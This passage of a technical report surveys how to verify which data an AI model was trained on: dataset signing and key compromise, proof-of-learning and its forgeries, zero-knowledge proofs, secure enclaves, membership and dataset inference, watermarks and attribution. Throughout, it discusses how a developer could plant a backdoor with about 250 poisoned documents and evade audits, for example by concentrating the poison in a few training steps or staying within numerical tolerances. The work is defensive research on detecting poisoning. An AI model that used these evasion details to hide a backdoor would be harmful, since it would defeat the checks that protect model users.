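Signing is less advanced for datasets. Google (2025) described it as a future goal and hoped that signed records would eventually automate much of the work of tracing a compromise. Speakers at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, presented a way to sign datasets with the same tool, by putting a model and its datasets in one signed list.

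A list of file hashes can be too coarse to show which item changed. If a supplier packs 500,000 photographs into 50 archives, a mismatch shows which archive has changed but not which of its 10,000 photographs. A Merkle tree over the individual photographs would identify the altered one.

The time of signing matters for models too. OpenSSF points out that platforms such as Kaggle and Hugging Face had no way to show that an uploaded model was the one that came out of training. A signature added at upload would be valid even if the model had been changed after training. The developer therefore has to sign the dataset before training starts and the model as soon as training ends. Even then, the two signatures don't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. Proving that requires other evidence, such as records from secure hardware.

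### When the key changes hands

A buyer who gets a company's signing keys, or a thief who copies them, can make valid signatures. In the handover example, where the supplier of customer-support conversations changed owners on 1 March, a poisoned April release signed with the old key would pass the signature check.

Giving a key an expiry date limits how long this can go on. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes four ways to sign a model: with a bare key, a certificate the signer made, a certificate from an outside authority, or Sigstore. A certificate includes an expiry date, but a bare key comes with no other information, so it has none unless the customer records one separately.

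Certificate expiry works properly only if signatures have independent timestamps. Suppose a supplier's certificate expires on 1 March. Its December release was independently timestamped that month, so the customer can keep accepting it. In April, another file arrives, signed with the same key and with a stated date of 20 February, but no timestamp. The customer should reject it, because whoever now holds the key could have signed it that morning.

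A certificate's expiry date offers less protection against someone who buys the supplier than against someone who steals its signing key. To renew a certificate, the holder typically has to prove control of a domain or an account, and the buyer of a company controls both. Sigstore has the same limitation, because someone who takes over the supplier's email address can log in and sign under the supplier's name, and the public log will record the signature as usual.

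The checking software also has to enforce the expiry date correctly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

Revocation ends a key's validity early. The holder or the certificate authority announces that nobody should trust the key after a certain date, and users' software checks for such announcements. Revocation can be quick. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says the company protected Firefox users within three hours of learning about a November 2026 incident at eMudhra, a certificate authority. Speed was important because a thief with an authority's signing key can create certificates for any website, while a thief with one website's key can impersonate only that site (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). A dataset platform that signed everything with one key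 would run a similar risk.

A response within three hours of disclosure may still come long after the theft. Mozilla can update its users' browsers remotely, but nobody can remove a poisoned dataset from a model that has already trained on it. A developer who learns that a key has been revoked needs to know which files arrived after it was stolen, and the log's dates are the best evidence of that.

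A dataset's users can require signatures from, for example, two of three people before accepting a release, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge it. This would also hinder someone like Jia Tan, who gained the right to publish xz Utils releases, but only if the other signers examined the release before signing. If all three signers work for the same company, anyone who buys the company gets all three keys. To guard against this, users can also require that one of the signatures come from a specific person outside the company.

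That outside signer can also help record changes of ownership. Before a sale closes, the old owner adds an entry to the public log that names the new owner, the date and the new key. The old owner, the new owner and the outside signer all sign the entry. Customers' software can then hold back new releases until a person has approved the change. A buyer who wants to hide the sale could skip the entry and keep using the old key, but would still need the outside signer to sign each release, and the signer can refuse if they have heard about the sale.

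### Signatures that have to last

People still download datasets from 2010, so a signature made today may have to stay trustworthy for fifteen years or more. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys behind most of today's signatures and forge new ones. The NSA and its partners therefore advised organisations in 2025 to use quantum-resistant signatures for training and fine-tuning data.

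*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. US agencies said the same day that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate, widespread threat. They didn't say which methods were affected.

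Outside experts have tried to infer from the NSA's advisory which signature methods are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA tells organisations to look for such curves, but its list of examples leaves out RSA, another older method. Garrett notes that the advisory even allows 2,048-bit RSA keys in some old systems, although experts had considered P-256 stronger than those. He thinks P-256 is "probably bad" but can't tell how bad.

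Browser makers are acting as if the suspicion is right. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. The cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi told reporters that nothing in the browser makers' announcements indicates a practical break today (*Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, 2026).

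The post-quantum replacements for older signatures look sound so far. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards after reviewing a separate set of results that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those results concern the lattice problems that underlie ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found the new attack would need more computing power than known attacks. NIST's statement does not endorse the older signatures, which the agency plans to retire sooner than it had intended, though it has given no dates. An executive order from June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures on the most important federal systems by the end of 2031.

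NIST also has a standard, SLH-DSA, that relies on hash functions instead of lattices. The cryptographers' panel recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace a broken method, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. A dataset's publisher could follow both suggestions by signing each root with ML-DSA and again with SLH-DSA.

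Existing hashes are still useful, since none of the examples in the NSA's list is a hash function. A company that saved its own SHA-256 hashes can check an old dataset even if the supplier's signature can be forged. A company that kept only the signature is less safe, because anyone who can forge signatures could replace the dataset and sign the new version. That company should check the old signature now, while there is still good reason to trust it, then sign the root again with a quantum-resistant key and get a new quantum-resistant timestamp. One signature covers the whole tree, so a dataset of five billion records needs no more signatures than a dataset of four.

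## Proving which data a model was trained on

Valid signatures on a dataset and a model don't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. A customer needs separate evidence that the developer trained the model on the whole dataset and nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's data.

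Developers might want to hide that they trained on copyrighted text or the answers to a test. A company hired to fine-tune someone else's model, or a single employee, could add a backdoor. The party that produces the evidence may therefore have a reason to falsify it. Catching 250 secretly added documents would be a demanding test of any method, and that number planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

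The methods in this section all need the developer's cooperation. The developer keeps a record of the training, produces a mathematical proof of it, or trains inside secure hardware.

### Training transcripts

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at different points in training, and record which examples they used between checkpoints. An auditor picks a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. Repeating a few stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

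The method was meant for disputes over who owns a model. It aims to stop a thief from inventing a plausible training history with less computation than training the model would take, so it offers little protection against a developer willing to use more. By 2022 researchers, including Jia, had also published ways to fake a history, and one follow-up was titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). In one attack, the forger picks a "random" starting point that is already close to the finished model. In another, they make up or reorder training examples so that each step moves the parameters in the desired direction.

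Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The evidence should hold up even against a developer with plenty of computing power. To block both attacks, they have the developer hash every example, then hash the combined list together with a number of its choosing. The result determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the developer no longer chooses either directly. Changing one letter in one example would change both completely, so a forger can't tailor the examples to a particular moment in training.

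They also found a way to check the checkpoints with little computation. For a while after training on a set of examples, a model does slightly better on them than on similar ones it has never seen. The auditor tests each checkpoint on a sample of the examples that the developer claims to have just used. If the model shows no such advantage, the transcript is probably false. Running the new checks on 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that the auditor repeats.

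The researchers tried four kinds of false transcript on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters.

| False transcript | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | A large jump in the parameters, and no memory of the earlier data after it |
| Interpolation | Hides the jump by inventing checkpoints in between | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data |
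| Subtraction | Skips some of the data it claims to have used | Too many of the claimed examples show no sign of memorisation |
| Addition | Trains on extra data that it doesn't declare | An unusually large change in the parameters, confirmed by repeating that stretch |

Added data is the hardest to detect, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of undisclosed documents. The experiment also tested only large additions, the smallest of which was 5% of one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents contain nearly 60 times fewer tokens and would fit into a single step of that training run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash that data in advance.

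### Why repeated training gives different numbers

An honest developer and an honest auditor can run the same training and get slightly different parameters. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the differences build up over thousands of steps. The auditor has to allow for some difference, and an attacker can try to hide within that allowance.

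In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. They ran honest training on ten types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training, and measured how much the results differed in their gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step adjusts the model's parameters. They used these measurements to set a limit, which fewer than 0.5% of honest results exceeded in the main tests. When a stretch of training was selected for checking, the limit exposed every shortcut they tried, including changing one input token.

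They then simulated an attacker who pushed a model towards wrong answers on 100 chosen examples while staying within the limits of each checking method. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, the attack worked on 86% of the examples, both with no checks and when the only check was a version of the memorisation test. With a check based on the overall distance between checkpoints, as in proof-of-learning, the attack never worked if the auditor had a checkpoint for every step, but it always worked if the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The gradient limit stopped it at both spacings.

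The researchers chose easy targets, examples on which the model was almost undecided. They also tested the memorisation check alone, whereas Choi and colleagues combine it with repeated training. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a transcript with widely spaced checkpoints allows small manipulations.

Checking 5% of the training required 14.3% more computation. But if all the poison were in one stretch of training, an auditor checking 5% would have a 95% chance of missing it. Su and colleagues therefore want the training company to put down a deposit that it loses if caught cheating. This could deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it's hard to know how large a deposit would deter someone who wants a backdoor in a valuable model.

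Another option is to force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The slowdown is much larger when developers split individual layers across chips, because the available settings then cut communication speed between the chips by 64% to 89%.

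### Checking random steps during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid much of the storage and hardware problem by checking the work during training. A program on the developer's own machines records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the parameters at every step. After recording each step, it randomly selects whether to repeat it, so the developer can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked. The program repeats about 1% of the steps and signs a log that an outsider can verify with little computation. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took at most 1.19 times as long.

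In their tests, the method caught added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the changes evenly over the training run. If repeating a bad step always exposes it, the chance of missing 250 documents depends on how many steps contain them:

250 steps with one document each: 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%

25 steps with ten documents each: 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78, or 78%

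1 step with all 250 documents: 0.99, or 99%

A dishonest developer would therefore concentrate the poison in a few steps. Souly and colleagues found that this wastes some of it, but a developer who controls the training can add more documents to compensate. To have a 95% chance of catching poison confined to 25 steps, the program would have to repeat about 11% of all steps.

The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the measured detection rates. In the worst case, someone could alter parameters without changing the fingerprint, and the guarantee then depends on comparing one randomly chosen parameter. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes in a small model, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

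A bigger worry is that the checking program runs on a computer controlled by the developer under suspicion. The researchers scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't modify or imitate it. A determined developer might succeed, especially if the reward is large.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In a proof of training, the developer first publishes hashes of the dataset and the model, which commit it to both. It then proves that it has a dataset and a model matching those hashes, and that running the stated training method on the dataset produces the model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for a method based on decision trees, requires that an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, that a dishonest one can't, and that the proof reveals nothing about the data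 or the model beyond the published commitments.

To build the proof, software translates the training calculations into equations over whole numbers and shows that they all hold. The calculations include the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. If the proof covers every step, secretly adding even one document anywhere would make it fail. Auditors don't have to repeat the training or trust the developer's hardware.

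These proofs are difficult to produce because they require so much computation. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved the training of networks with millions of parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reached much larger models by covering only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also restricts which parameters can change, and ties its proof to a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves something different, described below, and reports how much computation an earlier system, Kaizen, requires.

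| System | What it proves | Largest reported model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Updates to a whole network | About 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step |
| Kaizen | Updates to a whole image classifier | About 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

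The times come from different hardware and types of network, so they show only the rough scale. At 250 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on one chip. Liang and colleagues also mention a proof that a model was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one example. This proof can take around 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. For frontier models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

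zkLLMPoT is fast because it doesn't prove how the developer trained the model. The developer commits to the finished parameters, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. This stops the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test, but a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. Despite the words "Proof of Training" in its full title, the method can't establish which data the developer used.

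Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could become practical if developers saved hashes of intermediate results during training and later proved only the parts that an auditor picked at random. They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to training costs and that a working prototype could be ready within about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only part of their network for each token, which many leading developers rely on. Because auditors would check only a sample of the training steps, they could again miss poison concentrated in a few of the others.

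The proof is still valid if the committed dataset contains the 250 documents, and the customer can't find them because the data is secret. Someone trustworthy would have to review the dataset and sign its hash first. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority certifies the dataset before the developer fine-tunes a model on it. To save time, ZKPROV checks that the change in the model's parameters is consistent with the certified data instead of proving every training step. This is probably weaker evidence that the developer used no other data.

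### Secure hardware and signed pipelines

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer. Even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. Through attestation, the chip signs a statement about what it is running, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

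*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the main processor signs measurements, in effect hashes, of the software present at startup. A separate report from the GPU confirms that it is a genuine Nvidia chip in its confidential mode. Neither report identifies the training data, so the training program has to hash the data it reads and the model it produces, and include both hashes in a signed record. The chip gives the customer evidence of which program ran, but the evidence of which data it used comes from the program itself.

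*Atlas* (2025) applies this to the whole process of making a model. Each stage runs in an enclave and produces a signed record that includes the hash of the record before it. For the road-sign photographs, the first record might show that a particular filtering program turned dataset A into dataset B, and the next that a particular training program turned dataset B into model M. If someone adds 250 pictures between the stages, the training program's input no longer matches the filter's output. If someone fine-tunes model M outside the enclave, the model's hash no longer matches the one in the last record.

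Somebody still has to read the programs, because an attested training program could download extra data or carry it in its own code, and the chip would sign its hash as usual. The 250 documents are only a couple of megabytes of text. Liu and Sharma's system measures the size of the compiled training step so that a developer can't hide a large amount of data in it.

Secure hardware probably adds the least overhead of any way to cover a whole training run, although the best figures are for running models rather than training them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% when running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none with 70 billion. Training on many chips could slow down more because it involves much more communication between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer chips that also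 encrypt the connections between GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full training inside an enclave as often impractical on older GPUs that have no secure mode. Its method uses a secure main processor to recheck random parts of an ordinary GPU's work, which leaves some steps unchecked.

Enclaves also have known weaknesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, cites an attack called TELESCOPE that leaks data from Intel's enclaves through a neighbouring core's performance counters. An attacker who obtained the chip's signing key could forge attestations, though a leak alone doesn't let anyone alter the training. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to certify properties of large models, assumes that nobody swaps the GPUs or inserts a device between the processor and its memory. A developer that owns its data centre could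 do either. The assumption is more reasonable when the developer rents its machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

### Would they catch 250 documents?

The table assumes that a dishonest developer adds the documents secretly and that the auditor doesn't know what they contain.

| Method | Extra cost | What the developer reveals | What the auditor has to trust | Would it catch them? |
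|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with memorisation tests | About 1.3%, plus any repeated training | Data, code and checkpoints | Its own repeated training, within a tolerance | Probably not |
| Random checks during training | Up to 19% more time | Hashes, fingerprints and the starting model | A program on the developer's machines | Usually, if they are spread over many steps; rarely, if they are in a few |
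| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Impractical for pretraining large models | Hashes and usually the model's design | The proof software and its mathematics | Yes |
| Secure hardware | Low for running models, less certain for training | The training program, to a reviewer | The chip maker and whoever can reach the machines | Yes, if the hardware is sound and the program is honest |

For most companies that buy or fine-tune models today, secure hardware seems the best choice, preferably in a data centre that the developer doesn't control. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better for rival governments or companies that don't trust the same chip maker, but so far they are practical only for small models and short fine-tuning runs.

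All four methods would accept the 250 documents if the developer had unknowingly included them in its declared dataset. If somebody discovered the poison later, a customer could at least use Liu and Sharma's log to check whether a suspicious passage was in a model's training data.

The evidence also covers only training after the recorded starting point. A company could prove every step of its own fine-tuning and still release a model with a backdoor that was already in the base model it downloaded.

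## Inferring from a finished model what it was trained on

A company that downloads a base model rarely gets proof of how the developer trained it, and developers sometimes lose their own records. Either may have only the finished model and a suspicion about some dataset. They can still look for traces of the dataset in the model's behaviour, to show whether the developer used it or to find the source of something the model does wrong.

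### Testing one text at a time

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The basic score is the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts each next word well. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is weak evidence that the text was among them. But a common proverb has a low loss in almost any model, so testers compare the loss with a reference, such as the loss of another model that didn't train on the text. A proverb might have a loss of 0.9 in both models, but if a diary entry has a loss of 2.1 in the tested model and 2.9 in the reference model, the gap of 0.8 suggests that the tested model trained on the entry.

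The value of a membership inference test as evidence depends on how often it wrongly flags texts that were not in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 web pages, of which 100 were in the training data, and the test catches 30 of those. If it also flags 5% of the other pages, it produces 495 false positives. If it flags only 0.1% of them, it produces about 10. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed judging these tests by how many training texts they catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard.

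For a commercial model, nobody outside the developer can measure the false-positive rate properly, because that would mean retraining the model without the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still predict the books' text better than the same text with the hero renamed Leo Osborne, because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

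Near-copies may cause a similar problem. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often flag unseen examples that resemble a training example. If the same is true of text, and a website's new owner changed one sentence on a page, a test could flag both versions and so couldn't show whether the training copy came from before or after the change of owner.

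### Early successes and their dates

Some early membership tests on language models seemed to work well. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. But the two groups differ in subject and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a simple classifier that counted words without querying the model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, far better than any published membership test on that benchmark.

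Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed the same thing another way in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They replaced the older articles with others that the model had certainly not trained on, and a leading test still labelled the replacements as training data about as often as before.

Researchers usually report these results as an AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a more suspicious score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. To remove the date problem, Wang and colleagues took copies of the Pythia models saved about two-thirds of the way through training and compared training text used before that point with text used after it. The training order was random, so the two groups should not have differed in any other way. None of the six tests did better than guessing on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

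More computation helps somewhat. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 reference models, each trained on a different random half of a pool of text, to learn how the loss on each example changes when a model trains on it. For models of up to about a billion parameters trained for one pass over their data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made detection easier, with the AUC for one small model rising from 0.620 after a single pass to 0.744 after two passes over half the data. Hardly anyone could afford to train 128 reference models to test a frontier model this way.

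*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent comparison, tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. It matched training texts and unseen texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUC was only 0.68, achieved by one of the simplest methods, which compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression. Without this matching, one method's AUC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31, so a poorly matched comparison can make a method look either better or worse than it is.

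Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of data. On scientific papers, the better methods did no better than guessing, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the five best averaged 0.97 in the largest model. The number of copies in the training data did not explain this. A developer that has lost its records might therefore be able to confirm that it used a dataset like GSM8K, but not that it used a particular web page.

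Testers can often compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, which gives them a better reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison, focusing on the words the fine-tuned model fails to predict.

A developer who expects such a test can also rewrite the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting weakened the tests even though the model kept the underlying knowledge. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case over training on books, the court relied on documents and Anthropic's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

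### Adding up weak signals

Dataset inference tests a whole collection of texts at once. In Maini and colleagues' version, an author who suspects that a developer trained a model on their work gathers two sets of texts. One contains published texts that the developer may have used, and the other contains comparable texts that it could not have used, such as unpublished drafts. The author uses half of each set to find the combination of membership scores that best separates the two, then runs a statistical test on the other half to see whether the published texts look more like training data than the comparison texts do.

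Averaging makes this much more sensitive than testing one text. Suppose training shifts a score by only a tenth of its normal variation between texts, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. With 1,000 texts on each side, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045.

The shift of 0.1 is then about 2.2 times the uncertainty. A shift that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the developer had not used the texts. This probability is the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence that the developer used them.

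Maini and colleagues' test correctly identified training data from every part of The Pile that they tried, with no false positives. But they counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so the test would wrongly flag one in ten developers who hadn't trained on the data. That threshold might be strict enough for choosing what to investigate, but it is hardly strict enough to support an accusation.

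The calculation also assumes that the two sets differ only in whether the developer could have used them, but a final article is usually more polished than its drafts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found detectable differences even between randomly chosen blog posts by one author, and proposes having a language model write the comparison texts.

These methods are unreliable in practice. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Maini and colleagues' method wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks, probably because the parts it compared differed in style or difficulty. The method that uses synthetic comparison texts was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents, and in 23 of 32 with far more.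 The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only a model's written answers. In one test on closely matched data, it wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models that had not been trained on the suspect text, and in another it wrongly flagged 3 of 20.

A company can prepare for this problem by holding back a random sample of its data before training. In the handover example, the April release contained 6,600 new conversations. If the company set aside 1,000 of them at random, it would have a fair comparison set for testing whether a model had trained on that release, even if it later lost its records. Conversations from the July release would be a poor substitute because customers' questions change with the season.

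### Marks planted in advance

An owner can avoid having to find comparable data by adding a random mark before publishing. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages. Later it measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the model did not train on the chosen string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The p-value is the chosen string's rank, counting from the lowest loss, divided by the number of strings. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence if the choice is random and the string does not affect what other people publish.

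Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, estimated how many copies of a planted mark a large model's training data must contain for the mark to be detected. In place of planted marks, they used hashes, which served as random strings, that were already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Detection was reliable once a hash had occurred about 90 times, and some of the longest hashes were detectable after only 12. Hashes repeated many times within one document left weaker traces, much as Souly and colleagues found that poison was less effective when packed into a few training steps. The results are similar because a planted mark is in effect a small, harmless dose of poison.

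Random strings are easy to filter out. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested whether different watermarks survive filtering. A standard deduplication filter deleted about half of the identical passages but missed random strings of ten characters, which were too short for it. A filter designed to find watermarks caught both. Their own watermarks, differently worded passages about an invented dish called Heritage Pie, got through every filter. In small models trained from scratch, 256 such documents were enough for a significant result in a test based on the model's loss. For post-trained models, they propose asking questions about the dish, which doesn't require the loss. However, other people might copy an invented fact, and a model could then learn it from them.

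Rewriting has similar effects. In Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, random characters rarely survived but claims about companies usually did, so invented facts would probably survive rewriting better than random strings.

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, mark the wording instead. The owner has a language model rephrase each text several times, with a different secret bias towards certain words each time, then publishes one version and keeps the rest private. A model trained on the published version should predict it better than the others. In a model with a billion parameters, this test detected four benchmarks that had each appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the training text, with p-values from about 7 in 10,000 down to 7 in a million. A developer who paraphrased the data would probably erase this mark.

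"Radioactive" data carries a mark that affects what a model produces. Wei and colleagues describe an early version in which the owner makes small random changes to images. For text, the owner favours words from a secret list, and testers count how often those words appear in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the mark. Marking that share is feasible in fine-tuning, but in a 260-billion-token corpus it would mean marking 13 billion tokens.

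Marks can also show whether a model trained on the release from before or after a dataset changed owners, which is harder to determine with the other tests. To make this possible, a supplier could put different random strings in each release.

### From a bad answer back to the data

When a model produces bad output, its developer may not suspect any particular dataset. If the training data is available, the developer can search it for examples that may have caused the output.

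*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The tool searches the whole training corpus of an OLMo model, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It is fast because it looks up phrases in an alphabetical index of the corpus instead of reading every document. It keeps the longest and rarest matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

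Searching the training data for exact matches to a model's output could help trace a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the agent produced a fixed command, if the poisoned documents contained that command word for word. It would be little help with a preference for one company over another, which a model can express in words that none of the poisoned documents used. Small changes can also hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code made OLMoTrace much worse than a rival tool at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

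Influence estimates try to identify which training examples caused a particular output. They predict how the output would change if one example had counted for slightly more or less. Retraining the model without the example would test this directly, but doing so for every example takes too much compute, so the estimates use gradients instead. An example gets a high score if training on it changes the model in a way that also makes the output more likely, even if the example and the output share no wording.

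Liu and colleagues consider the usual calculation for tracing an output back to training data intractable for trillions of tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes one that takes less computation. It trains one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then compares their losses on the training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted harmful examples, backdoors and false facts in fine-tuning sets, which are a more manageable size, to test whether tracing methods ranked the planted examples near the top.

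A high score suggests that an example influenced the model but doesn't prove it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the examples or changed their weight. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. A developer should therefore retrain without the suspected examples, at least on a small scale, before blaming whoever supplied them.

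Both approaches need a bad output to start from, so they can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. They also identify only a document, so the developer still needs the provenance record to learn who controlled the document's source when they downloaded it.

### Evidence that a developer left data out

A negative result from these tests is weak evidence that a developer never trained on a dataset later found to contain poison. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on seven medical models whose training had included a set of exam questions, and it did not detect the questions in any of them. They also inferred that Google's Gemma 3 models had probably not been trained on GSM8K, since the tests gave little sign of it. That inference is reasonable, because dataset inference did detect GSM8K in OLMo 2, but it isn't proof. A missing mark is also weak evidence, since a filter may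 have removed the mark and kept the text around it.

| Method | Showing that a developer used a dataset | Showing that it didn't | Finding the source of a bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Weak for most text, better for some curated sets | No | No, because it needs a suspect text |
| Dataset inference | Useful if comparable unseen texts exist | No | Can point to a whole dataset at most |
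| Planted marks | Strong, if the owner marked the data before release | No | Can show which marked release the model trained on |
| OLMoTrace | Finds exact text in an open corpus | Only for exact wording | Good when the output copies its source |
| Influence estimates | No, because they start from known training data | No | A list of suspects to check by retraining |

An exact search of the full corpus comes closest to showing that a text was absent, although it would miss a paraphrase. It also works only if the developer handed over the corpus it really used. To confirm that, an outsider needs one of the proofs made with the developer's cooperation, because the model alone isn't enough.

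## Screening data for poison and recovering from a compromise

Developers can screen data for poison before training, even if they don't suspect a particular source. Screening software usually checks only the content of each example, so it works best on poison that looks different from the rest of the data.

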